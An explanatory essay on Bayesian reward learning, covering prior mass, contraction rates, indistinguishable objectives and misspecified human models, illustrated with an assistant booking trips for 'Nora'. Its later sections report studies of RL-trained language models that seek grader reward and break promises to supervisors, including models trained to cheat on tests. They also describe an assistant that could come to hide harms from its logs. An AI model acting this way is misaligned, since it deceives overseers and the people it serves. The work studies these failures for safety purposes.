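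Two other conditions concern the rest of the hypothesis space. Apart from a part with extremely little prior mass, at most about e^(nε_n²) balls of radius ε_n must be enough to cover it. The proof then compares the same numerator and denominator as before, as Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, sets out:

1. With high probability, the denominator is at least the neighbourhood's prior mass times e^(−2nε_n²). By the mass condition, this is at least e^(−(C+2)nε_n²).
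2. For each ball of hypotheses far from the truth, a statistical test can tell the ball from the truth with an exponentially small chance of error. The number of balls is limited, so the tests still work when combined. If "far" means a large enough multiple of ε_n, the expected contribution of the distant hypotheses to the numerator is at most e^(−(C+4)nε_n²), apart from a vanishing chance that the tests fail.
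3. The ratio is at most e^(−2nε_n²), which goes to zero.

Kleijn and Zhao show that the requirement on V is unnecessary under a mild extra assumption. Using the simpler condition with C = 1, the smallest radius that satisfies it for Nora corresponds to knowing θ to within about 0.18 after 1,000 choices and 0.023 after 100,000. If the prior density were a million times lower throughout this part of the range, the figures would be 0.41 and 0.043. The theorem's guarantee is for some multiple of these radii, but the comparison shows that a thin prior matters little here, since it roughly doubles the error and more data make up the difference.

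### When the nearby mass is too small

*Lower bounds for posterior rates with Gaussian process priors* (Castillo, 2008) uses the same fraction to prove a converse. If the prior mass of a set of hypotheses is at most e^(−2nα_n²) times that of a KL neighbourhood of radius α_n, the set's posterior probability goes to zero, even if the set contains the truth. The posterior therefore can't concentrate on a small ball around the truth if that ball has too little prior mass compared with the region slightly further away.

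A prior over curves illustrates this. Suppose the assistant is learning how Nora's dislike of a journey grows with its length, and the true relationship is a smooth curve. Castillo studies a model in which the learner observes a curve through noise. The prior generates curves by adding sine and cosine waves of random heights. A number α controls how quickly the waves' typical height shrinks as their frequency rises, so a larger α produces smoother curves. For every α, the prior gives positive mass to every neighbourhood of every curve, with distance measured by average squared error.

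If the true curve is at least as smooth as the prior's typical curves, the posterior's error shrinks like n^(−α/(2α+1)) and no faster. A rough prior with α = 1/2, whose curves are about as jagged as a stock price chart, gives n^(−1/4). A smoother prior with α = 2 gives n^(−2/5) if the true curve is also that smooth. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes a hundred million observations with the rough prior and a hundred thousand with the smooth one. Castillo describes the posterior mass as lying in a ring around the truth, with almost none near the truth itself.

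Something similar can happen temporarily with only one parameter. Suppose the designers assign a mass of 10⁻⁹ to the range from 0.9 to 1.1 and 10% to values close to θ = 0.85. The true range then starts 18.4 nats behind and needs about 8,000 choices to catch up.

The shortfall in that example is a fixed number of nats, which enough data eventually overcomes. With the rough prior over curves, the mass near the truth falls increasingly fast as the radius shrinks, so each improvement in accuracy requires disproportionately more data. The posterior still converges, but at a slower rate than it would with a better prior.

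### The cost of each extra parameter

Real objectives have more than one parameter. If d smooth parameters describe what Nora wants, the KL neighbourhood is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, and its volume is proportional to ε^d. Setting ε² to 1/n gives a prior mass proportional to n^(−d/2), as long as the prior density is positive and continuous near the truth. The cost of finding the neighbourhood is therefore about

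(d/2) ln n nats

| Parameters | Cost after 1,000 observations | Single objective with the same cost | Cost after 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 nats | prior of 3% | 6.9 nats |
| 10 | 35 nats | prior of 10⁻¹⁵ | 69 nats |
| 100 | 345 nats | prior of 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 691 nats |
| 1,000 | 3,454 nats | prior of 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰ | 6,908 nats |

The learner's total excess log loss rises with n because more data make finer distinctions between objectives possible, and each distinction adds to the loss. But the total rises only logarithmically, so the average per observation falls. With ten parameters, the average drops from 0.035 nats at 1,000 observations to 0.00007 at a million.

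The formula leaves out a constant that depends on the prior's density near the truth. If the density there is a thousand times lower than it could be, this constant adds 6.9 nats to the result at any n. Small errors in many dimensions can add more. A prior that is half as dense as it could be in each of 100 independent dimensions adds 69 nats.

If every choice is as noisy as Nora's choice between train and flight, an assistant that always predicts 50–50 loses only 0.11 nats per choice, or 111 nats over 1,000 choices. For a 100-parameter objective, a guarantee of losing at most 345 nats over those choices is therefore worthless. Going by the leading term alone, the guarantee becomes better than guessing only after about 3,700 choices.

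The same penalty appears in PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a learner's error on new data without assuming that the truth is among its hypotheses. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) explains that choosing the best of M predictors adds a ln M term to the bound, and that in a continuous space the KL divergence between the learner's final distribution and its prior replaces this term. If the final distribution is the prior restricted to a neighbourhood, that divergence is exactly ln(1/mass), where mass is the neighbourhood's prior probability.

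Counting parameters can greatly underestimate the prior mass near a simple truth when many parameter settings produce the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory covers such models. It replaces d/2 with a number λ that describes how fast the volume of the neighbourhood shrinks, and λ is at most d/2 if the prior has positive density near the truth. Suppose Nora's concern about emissions is the product of two parameters, how much she cares about the climate (a) and how much she thinks flying affects it (b), and the true product is zero. If the KL divergence is (ab)² and the prior is uniform on the square from −1 to 1 in each parameter, then 14% of the square lies within 0.001 nats of the truth. With a divergence of a² + b², as in an ordinary model, only 0.08% would. The negative logs of these masses are 2.0 and 7.1 nats, even though both models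 have two parameters.

### Full support without learning

A prior can give positive mass to every neighbourhood of the truth and still lead the learner to the wrong answer, if the neighbourhoods are of the wrong kind. *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes an unusually simple case. The same problem could arise when Nora's assistant learns the distribution of her departure times. She nearly always leaves in the morning, but the designers' guess, H, is that departures are uniform over the day.

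To avoid relying on H, they use a Dirichlet process, a standard prior over distributions. It has a setting α, which works like the number of observations the guess is worth. After N departures, the assistant's estimate is a weighted average of H and the observed frequencies:

weight on H = α/(α + N), weight on the data = N/(α + N)

With α fixed at 10, the guess has a weight of only 1% after 1,000 departures. But the designers aren't sure how much to trust their guess, so they put a prior on α and infer its value from the data.

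This is where it goes wrong. Every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so the model expects exact repeats, and it expects fewer of them when α is large. Departure times recorded with unlimited precision never repeat. The assistant treats each new time as evidence for a larger α, and therefore for trusting H more. Linero shows that the outcome depends on how quickly the prior on α falls off:

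- With a half-normal prior, which falls off very fast, α grows more slowly than N and the assistant learns the true distribution.
- With an exponential prior, α grows in proportion to N. If the exponential has a mean of 1, the guess keeps about 32% of the weight forever.
- With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, α grows faster than N and the assistant becomes certain of H, however many mornings it observes.

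The true distribution is in the support of all three priors in the weak sense, provided that H covers every possible time. But the KL divergence from a continuous distribution to a discrete one is infinite, so no KL neighbourhood of the truth has any mass and Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply. The half-normal prior again shows that learning is possible without Schwartz's condition, but nothing guarantees it.

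David Freedman found the first examples of this kind in 1963. He built a prior whose support includes the truth but whose posterior concentrates on a different distribution. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) records the objection that one had to know the truth to construct such a prior. In 1986, Persi Diaconis and Freedman found inconsistency with a prior that looked natural. Linero, who came across the departure-time type of mistake while reviewing a paper, says many statisticians still assume that inconsistency happens only in contrived cases. But *Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function* calls Freedman's example "neither pathological nor rare".

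Failures are much less common once the KL condition holds. The condition guarantees weak consistency, but the posterior can still be inconsistent in Hellinger distance. *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency* (2025) treats this remaining failure as pathological and notes that the known counterexample is intricate.

Ordinary models of noisy choice are fairly safe. If the assistant's estimate of the reward difference between two trips is within 0.1 of the truth, the KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities is at most 0.00125 nats, whatever the true difference. So if the reward has finitely many bounded parameters, a prior that gives positive mass to every small region of their values also gives positive mass to every KL neighbourhood. The danger is greater for flexible priors over whole distributions or over infinitely many possible outcomes, which may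 seem to cover every possibility but give no mass to small KL neighbourhoods of the truth.

### What counts as close for a reward function

The theorems so far measure closeness by the probabilities of observations. A designer might care instead about closeness in the reward parameters, or in the policy, the rule for choosing actions that the assistant derives from them. An assistant can be close by one measure and far by another. If it estimates θ as 3, it predicts that Nora will take the train 95% of the time instead of 73%, but it books the same train.

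In *KD-BIRL*, Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023) prove a consistency theorem for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and describe it as the first guarantee of its kind. Their method learns a new task's reward function from demonstrations, using data from other tasks whose reward functions are known. It estimates the likelihood from those tasks by kernel density estimation, which treats behaviour as more probable under a given reward function when similar behaviour occurred under similar reward functions.

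The theorem assumes, as Schwartz did, that every KL neighbourhood of the true reward function has positive prior mass. It also assumes that the set of reward functions is closed and bounded and that the known tasks cover it well enough. As the demonstrations and the known-task data both grow without limit, nearly all the posterior mass goes to reward functions that predict almost the same behaviour as the true one. Mandyam and colleagues don't prove a convergence rate, and their experiments don't closely match the theorem's assumptions, because the known tasks come from only two to four reward functions.

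An experiment in a five-by-five grid with a reward in one corner shows why the choice of distance matters. The method's average estimate had its highest reward in the correct corner, so the resulting policy would take an agent to the right place. But its reward parameters for some of the other squares were wrong, which would become a problem if something blocked the corner.

Convergence rates are known for methods that don't use a prior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, with an expert who acts somewhat randomly but favours high reward. When one of these rewards explains the expert and the environment is deterministic, the KL divergence between true and predicted behaviour and the squared error in the weights both fall in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrated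 action sequences. Earlier results guaranteed only rates of 1/√n.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure error in the weights by how much an error in each direction changes behaviour. Near the truth, the squared error measured this way equals the KL divergence up to a constant factor. They also prove that in this setting no method, including a Bayesian one, can do much better than d/n, even if it knows in advance that the weights lie in some small region. A better prior can reduce the number of demonstrations needed early on, but with enough data it can't improve the rate across a whole region of possible objectives.

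Their rate also agrees with the classical result for how error depends on the dimension d. In that result, the expected KL error after k demonstrations is about d/(2k). Summing over k from 1 to n gives about (d/2) ln n, the same total as the argument from prior mass.

Neither result gives a contraction rate for a Bayesian reward learner, but the Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart theorem does in simple cases. If the reward is bounded with d identifiable weights, the noisy choices are independent, and the prior is smooth and positive near the truth, then the neighbourhood's mass is about n^(−d/2). The condition therefore holds when ε_n² is of the order of (d ln n)/n, which is the d/n rate with an extra logarithm.

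*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures error as the reward lost when an agent acts on the learned objective. The learner chooses which environments from a list the expert demonstrates in. Its loss in every environment on the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the list's length. In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version of the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as a learner that cycled through the mazes did with 100.

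For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has a second term that more demonstrations do not reduce. It comes from features of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but not in any of the old ones. For example, if Nora has only booked trips within Europe, her choices may contain no information about how much she minds jet lag.

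## Objectives that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose Nora strongly dislikes jet lag but has only travelled within Europe. The assistant's prior gives 10% to her true objective and 90% to a rival that is identical except that jet lag doesn't matter. Both assign the same probability to every trip within Europe, so every likelihood ratio is 1, and after ten thousand bookings the odds are still one to nine. If the data eventually rule out every hypothesis that predicts something different, the probability of the true objective approaches w/W, where w is its prior mass and W is the total prior mass of all the hypotheses that predict the same data, including the true one. Because the long-run result depends on this ratio, w itself can be tiny. A true objective with a prior of 40% ends up at 44% if its only indistinguishable rival has 50%, but one with a prior of 10⁻⁶ ends up at 99.9% if its only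 indistinguishable rival has 10⁻⁹.

The prior needed to avoid effective exclusion falls exponentially as data accumulate if the rival objective predicts different choices, but it doesn't fall if the data can't distinguish the rival from the true objective. For example, Nora might ask for a trip to Tokyo, and the assistant could add a stopover. The stopover lowers her reward by 1 unit if jet lag doesn't bother her and raises it by 6 if it does. At odds of one to nine that jet lag bothers her, the expected gain is 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.3, so the assistant leaves the stopover out, exactly as it would with w = 0. It would include the stopover only if the odds were better than one to six, and more European bookings can't change the odds because both objectives predict the same choices in Europe.

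### The objective and the human model come as a pair

Nora could settle the jet lag question by flying to Tokyo a few times. More trips would not resolve a deeper ambiguity, because her behaviour depends both on what she wants and on how she turns wants into choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) calls how a person turns wants into choices a planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, so a person's behaviour is p(R). Nora's planner contains all of her skill, bias and confusion, and it serves as the human model.

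Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, they prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. Their proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Nora's train journeys therefore fit the hypothesis that she wants high emissions but is very bad at achieving them.

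A learner with no assumptions about the planner can't guarantee low regret either. For any reward function and its negative, a policy's regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst possible results, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. The general result, which Mindermann and Armstrong take from earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues, is that for every policy there is a reward function under which it incurs at least half of the largest possible regret.

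Although a preference for simple hypotheses usually weakens theorems of this kind, Mindermann and Armstrong show that it doesn't help here, because several absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the hypothesis. The usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's prior mass for each extra bit.

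| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward | Zero for everything | She wants nothing and takes trains anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, slips included |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |

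If a pair fits Nora's behaviour, applying its planner to its reward function reproduces that behaviour. No fitting pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each pair in the table consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so all three are within a small constant of the minimum length. A fourth pair reverses both the true planner and the true reward. It is only two minus signs longer than the true pair, and it implies that Nora wants the opposite of what she wants.

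The remaining step is to argue that the true pair is much longer than the minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong call this a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable pair. They argue that a faithful account of human bias needs a lot of detail that behaviour alone doesn't supply. In one experiment, people changed what they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to specify how much of each price came from preference and how much from error. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, and individuals change their minds about which choices were rational.

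If the true pair takes 100 more bits to describe than the absurd ones, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰ of theirs, and no observation of Nora will change that ratio. The harm depends on which rival has the mass. For an assistant that maximises expected reward, the pair with zero reward is harmless however probable it is, because it adds nothing to the value of any action. The reversed pair cancels the true one if the two have equal mass, which leaves the assistant indifferent between all trips. If the true pair has even slightly more mass, a scaled-down copy of Nora's real reward function remains, and it ranks trips correctly. But if the pair in which she wants exactly what she does had 10³⁰ times the mass of the true pair, it would make the assistant copy her bookings, including her mistakes, unless its own reversed version cancelled it almost exactly.

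The argument also has a loophole, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program. But choosing the language is another way of choosing the prior, and the designer would have to know the true pair already to design this one.

### Ways to break the tie

Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding normative assumptions, which are beliefs about rewards or planners that observation can't supply. The designers use these assumptions to move prior mass away from the absurd pairs. They could assume that people do better than chance by their own standards. That would remove the pair in which Nora hates everything she does. It would also remove the reversed pair, provided her real planner does better than chance. If the designers also assumed that people care about results such as cost and emissions rather than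 about the act of clicking on a particular trip, that would remove the copying pair.

People often agree when they judge one another's preferences and mistakes. Since the theorem also applies to human observers, Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people must share such assumptions. This is encouraging because it means that a workable prior exists, though people may not be able to write it down.

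The assistant could also gather richer evidence by asking Nora whether the flight was a mistake. But her answer is also behaviour, and it supports one pair over another only if the assistant assumes something about how her answers relate to her wants. Mindermann and Armstrong mention research in which the order of the questions changed what people reported about their own values. Still, the assumption that Nora is usually right when she calls something a mistake is much easier to defend than a complete theory of her biases, and it could settle many cases at once.

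Observing the human in more varied environments doesn't help on its own, because a planner that ignores the reward in one environment can ignore it in all of them. Variety helps once the designers have fixed the human model, or at least narrowed it down.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguity

Even with a correct human model, the data usually fit more than one reward function equally well, which researchers call partial identifiability. If two objectives lead to the same policies in every situation, it doesn't matter which one the assistant believes. Harm comes from objectives that lead to the same policies in the situations the assistant has seen but different policies in those it will meet.

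*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) uses two standards for treating reward functions as equivalent in a given environment. The looser one requires the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires the same ranking of all policies. The difference matters when the best option is unavailable. For example, two objectives for a travel-booking assistant may both rank the train first but rank the coach and the flight in opposite orders. An assistant with the wrong objective then makes a bad booking when the trains are sold out.

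Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in an environment exactly when three kinds of change, in any order, turn one into the other:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- **Potential shaping** gives credit for reaching a state and takes it back on leaving. For example, one version of Nora's objective might reward a confirmed booking and deduct the same credit, adjusted for discounting, when she travels. Over time the credits cancel, apart from an amount that depends only on where she started.
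- **Redistribution** changes the rewards of individual outcomes but keeps the expected reward of each action the same.

Potential shaping is harmless in any environment with the same discount factor. Scaling is harmless once the assistant has settled on one objective, but not while it is averaging over several, because multiplying an objective's rewards by ten then has the same effect as multiplying its probability by ten.

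Redistribution is harmless only while the odds of each outcome stay the same. Suppose Nora's usual train is cancelled one time in ten. She gives 10 points to a train that runs and −10 to a cancelled one. A rival objective gives both outcomes 8, as if she didn't mind cancellations. The flight, which always leaves, is worth 5 under either objective.

| | Train runs | Train cancelled | Expected value, 10% cancelled | Expected value, 60% cancelled |
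|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's objective | 10 | −10 | 8 | −2 |
| Rival objective | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In an ordinary week the train is worth 8 under both objectives, so they predict the same behaviour, and observing it doesn't change their relative odds. During a strike that cancels 60% of trains, Nora's objective favours the flight, but the rival still favours the train. If the rival has most of the prior mass, an assistant that has made no apparent mistakes for years will book Nora on a train that will probably be cancelled.

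Nora's choice during the strike also provides the missing evidence. Under the noisy-choice model of the earlier sections, she books the flight that week with probability 0.999 under the true objective and 0.047 under the rival. Seeing her book it once multiplies the odds in favor of the true objective by 21, more than any number of ordinary weeks could. But this helps only if Nora makes the booking herself. If the assistant is already booking for her, it will either learn from a result that harms her or learn nothing.

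According to Villin and colleagues, earlier research found that demonstrations in as few as two environments can remove the ambiguity if the environments work differently enough. No amount of data from a single environment can reveal, for example, the rewards of states that nobody there can enter. These results assume that the learner knows how the expert chooses. Villin and colleagues extend their results to an expert who deviates from the assumed model, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal.

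### Harm that occurred and harm that was recorded

Bengio and colleagues consider a machine that learns about harm from records. It could hypothesize that a record marks harm when harm has occurred, or that it marks harm when the recording system registers harm. The two hypotheses agree as long as the system works properly, so their relative odds stay at the prior odds.

Suppose Nora's assistant learns to avoid stranding her overnight from a log that labels each trip "stranded" or "fine". It considers two hypotheses, that the objective is to prevent real harm or that it is to prevent recorded harm, and both allow for a wrong label one time in a hundred. One night the log's server is down, Nora sleeps in a railway station, and the trip gets the label "fine". The real-harm hypothesis gave that label a probability of 1%, while the recorded-harm hypothesis, which takes the outage into account,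 gave it 99%. The odds in favor of real harm, the right objective, fall by a factor of 99. Three such outages reduce them by a factor of 970,299, so prior odds of a million to one would fall to about even.

The evidence eventually favours the wrong objective because that objective predicts the log better. An assistant that accepts this objective has a reason to keep Nora's bad nights out of the log, whether or not it prevents them.

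The designers could add a hypothesis that combines the right objective, that Nora minds being stranded, with an accurate account of the log, which misses strandings when the server is down. This hypothesis predicts the same labels as the one about recorded harm, both before and after the outage. The labels therefore no longer lower its odds against that hypothesis, but they don't raise them above what the prior set either. Bengio and colleagues don't expect the data to single out the right hypothesis even if every record is accurate, and they suggest a cautious decision rule that takes both into account.

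### When the human model is wrong

An assistant could avoid some of these problems by learning Nora's biases along with her objective. According to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn biases from behaviour across similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. If designers have to supply the human model, it will contain mistakes.

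Such a mistake can overturn a high prior, as with the trip that Nora booked out of habit. Suppose the assistant expects her to follow her objective 80% of the time. Nora cares about emissions, but the booking page lists flights first and she books in a hurry, so she takes the flight six times out of ten. The true objective then falls behind the cost objective by an average of 0.28 nats per choice. Even if the true objective starts with a prior of 99.9999%, the cost objective is about as probable after 50 bookings.

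Skalse and Abate give an exact condition under which a wrong model of human behavior is harmless when data are unlimited. The person must behave as the model would predict for someone with an equivalent objective. A model that misjudges how noisy Nora's choices are can meet this condition, since the error may only rescale the inferred rewards. A model that ignores the order of options on the booking page doesn't meet it, because it makes someone who cares about emissions look like someone who cares about cost.

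Hong and colleagues study how large an error in the inferred reward can result from a small error in the human model. They measure the model's error by the KL divergence between real and predicted behaviour, and they infer the reward by maximum likelihood, which uses no prior. Their worst-case result is for continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of demonstrations, there is a human whose behaviour is as close as you like to the model's predictions in every situation, but whose true reward parameters differ from the inferred ones by a squared error more than half the largest that the parameter space allows.

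The construction changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. A spike of probability around one precise pedal position can be narrow enough to hardly affect the KL divergence but still change the likelihood of that position enormously. Real people are unlikely to have biases that coincide with the data in this way, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial.

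They also prove a reassuring bound for smoother behaviour. If the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, for both the real human and the model, then the expected squared error in the parameters is at most 2/c times the KL divergence, where c measures how strongly the log-probability curves. Roughly, the assumption means that an action that has become less attractive as a parameter rises can't become more attractive again as the parameter rises further.

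For Nora's choice between train and flight, with θ anywhere from −5 to 5, c is about 0.0066. If she takes the train 70% of the time when the model predicts 73.1%, the KL divergence is 0.0024 nats, and the bound allows an error in θ of up to 0.85. The assistant actually infers θ = 0.85 instead of 1, an error of 0.15. The bound is loose, but it shrinks to zero as the human model improves.

The experiments support the milder picture. In small grid mazes, simulated people either overestimated their control over their movements or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. In the game Lunar Lander, simulated pilots misjudged the effect of their engines or were still learning to fly. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the human model. Hong and colleagues then recorded ten real people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and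 crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers trained an imitation of the players and moved the assumed human model step by step from near-perfect play towards that imitation. The inferred reward improved as the model got closer, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a disaster.

This is decent evidence that ordinary biases don't behave like the worst case, but it comes from easy problems, each with only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. The analysis also assumes that correctly modelled data would identify the reward uniquely, which rules out cases like the earlier examples, where the odds between objectives stay fixed. A more accurate model of the human can't separate objectives that are indistinguishable in this way.

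### Trained models that please the grader

A problem similar to the recorded-harm problem arises in training large language models. In reinforcement learning (RL), an automatic grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to get high scores behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

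Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to reward. This is not Bayesian updating, because the model doesn't start with a prior over objectives and training doesn't reweight objectives by how well they predict the data. Training also changes parameters that many behaviours share, so it can produce behaviour that was absent at the start, whereas a Bayesian hypothesis with zero prior mass stays at zero.

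The arithmetic can look similar all the same. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows the replicator equation from population genetics, in which a behaviour's share grows at a rate proportional to its reward advantage over the average. For two behaviours with constant rewards r₁ and r₂, this implies

ln(ratio of shares) = ln(initial ratio) + k(r₁ − r₂)t

where t is the amount of training and k is a constant. A difference in reward replaces the difference in log-likelihood, and the initial share matters only through its logarithm, like w. If the rewards are equal, the ratio never moves. With a constant fitted to a single training run, a version of the equation predicted the reward gained across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. Measurements taken before RL began also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would spread or fade under different reward functions.

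A trait can spread during training even if the reward function doesn't mention it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a simple policy with a trait that has no effect on reward but tends to accompany high-quality actions. The trait becomes more common during training, or rarer if the correlation is negative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, to find out what drives misaligned traits.

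Grader-pleasing is one such trait, and watching a model during normal training won't reveal it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore create a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. They fine-tune two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then face a coding task that they can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that follows its developers should respond to what it believes about the leadership, and one that seeks reward should respond to what it believes about the grader. Højmark and colleagues put the beliefs in training documents because a capable model might recognise a statement in the prompt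 as a test.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one RL run, without safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A late version did so 87% and 9% of the time. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late versions also sided more with the grader over users and developers on coding style, although the strength of the trend varied. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

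If pleasing the grader and following the developers had always earned equal reward, the replicator equation would predict no trend. The most likely explanation for the trend is that pleasing the grader sometimes earned more. Højmark and colleagues point out that this general strategy scores well across many kinds of task.

RL may not lead every model to try to please its grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and didn't find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it is weak evidence about o3.

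More varied training may not help either. For a Bayesian learner with a correct human model, varied environments are the best way to separate objectives that look alike. In RL, a model that correctly anticipates each new grader still scores as well as one that does what its developers intend, so training doesn't penalise it. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which variety favours reward-seeking, because working out what the grader rewards earns reward in every environment, while habits specific to one task earn it only there. In that toy model, sufficiently varied training would still produce reward-seeking even if developers made it much rarer at the start.

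## How the true objective gets excluded, and what the learner then concludes

An objective with zero prior mass stays at zero probability whatever the data, whereas one that the data can't separate from its rivals keeps its share of the probability. Designers can exclude an objective by failing to think of it. The software that carries out Bayes' rule can also exclude objectives the designers did think of, because it can rarely track them all.

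### Exclusion by design

The simplest way to exclude the true objective is to leave out a feature it depends on. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table. Each objective in the robot's hypothesis space is a set of weights on three features of a movement: its efficiency, the cup's distance from the table and the cup's distance from a laptop. If someone wants the robot to keep the cup away from their body, no set of weights expresses that, so the true objective has zero mass under every prior over the weights.

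A programming error can have the same effect. Suppose the designers of Nora's assistant accidentally write a plus sign before emissions in the reward formula. The assistant may consider a thousand positive weights for emissions, but all of them imply that Nora wants more emissions.

The hypothesis space can also contain the true objective but lack the right model of the human. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Her real reward function is in the robot's hypothesis space, but no hypothesis pairs it with the options she considered.

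Occasionally a single observation reveals the problem. Kleijn and Zhao give the example of a statistician who assumes that measurement errors are never negative, when a few are. Eventually an observation has zero probability under every hypothesis in the prior, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined. The same would happen to an assistant that assumed Nora had a strict budget, if she refused a trip at €400 and accepted another at €500. Noisy models of choice avoid this by giving every choice some probability, but then a wrong hypothesis space no longer produces an obvious error.

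### Exclusion by computation

Now suppose the designers did include the true objective, with a prior of 10⁻⁶, in a space too large to search exhaustively. A common shortcut is to draw a sample of candidates from the prior and update only those. The probability that 10,000 draws include the true objective is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the assistant works with a list on which the true objective has zero mass. An even chance of including it takes about 693,000 draws, and a 95% chance takes about 3 million.

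A low prior is therefore a much bigger problem when the learner relies on sampling. Making w a thousand times smaller adds only about 15 choices against the distant rival of the earlier examples if inference is exact, but it multiplies the number of draws needed from the prior by a thousand, since that number grows in proportion to 1/w. An exact learner could overcome a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ in about 2,000 choices, but no computer could draw enough candidates to find such an objective by chance.

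In continuous spaces, the sample only needs to include an objective close to the true one. For Nora's single number θ, about 2% of the prior is close enough for 1,000 choices, so 10,000 draws would include about 200 good candidates. With ten parameters, the share can be around 10⁻¹⁵, so 10,000 draws would almost certainly include none.

A sample that includes the true objective can still lose it. Particle filters, a standard sampling method, redraw the sample as evidence arrives, copying candidates in proportion to how well they predicted it. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is true, and the rest all get Nora's preference backwards. If she picks the better option, the true objective gets 2.7 copies on average, with a 7% chance of getting none. If she picks the worse one, the true objective averages 0.37 copies, with a 69% chance of getting none. Overall, the filter has a 23% chance of losing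 the true objective at the first redraw.

Pruning also excludes objectives, but deliberately, to save computation. For example, a program might delete every objective whose probability falls below 0.1%. A true objective with a prior of 10⁻⁶ is deleted immediately. One with a prior of 1% survives at first, but the program deletes it if Nora's bad choices ever outnumber her good ones by three, which has a 5% chance of happening. With a prior of 0.2%, a single bad choice at the start is enough, and the chance of deletion rises to 37%. An exact learner would recover from the same unlucky start.

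Variational approximation replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, such as the normal distributions. Closeness is usually measured by the KL divergence from the approximation to the posterior, which heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalises missing a region where the posterior has some. Suppose the assistant's belief about θ is a mixture of two normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The one centred on −2 has 90% of the probability, and the one centred on the true value of 1 has 10%. A single normal distribution matching the larger component has a divergence of 0.11 nats, against 2.3 nats for one matching the smaller component. A wide normal distribution covering both also does worse than the one matching the larger component, because it puts probability in the empty gap between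 them.

The approximation therefore keeps the cluster around −2. The true value lies ten standard deviations from that cluster's centre, where the density is e⁻⁵⁰ times the peak. Objectives near the truth were about 2 nats behind before the approximation and are now 50 nats behind. They still have positive mass, but the approximation has excluded them for most purposes.

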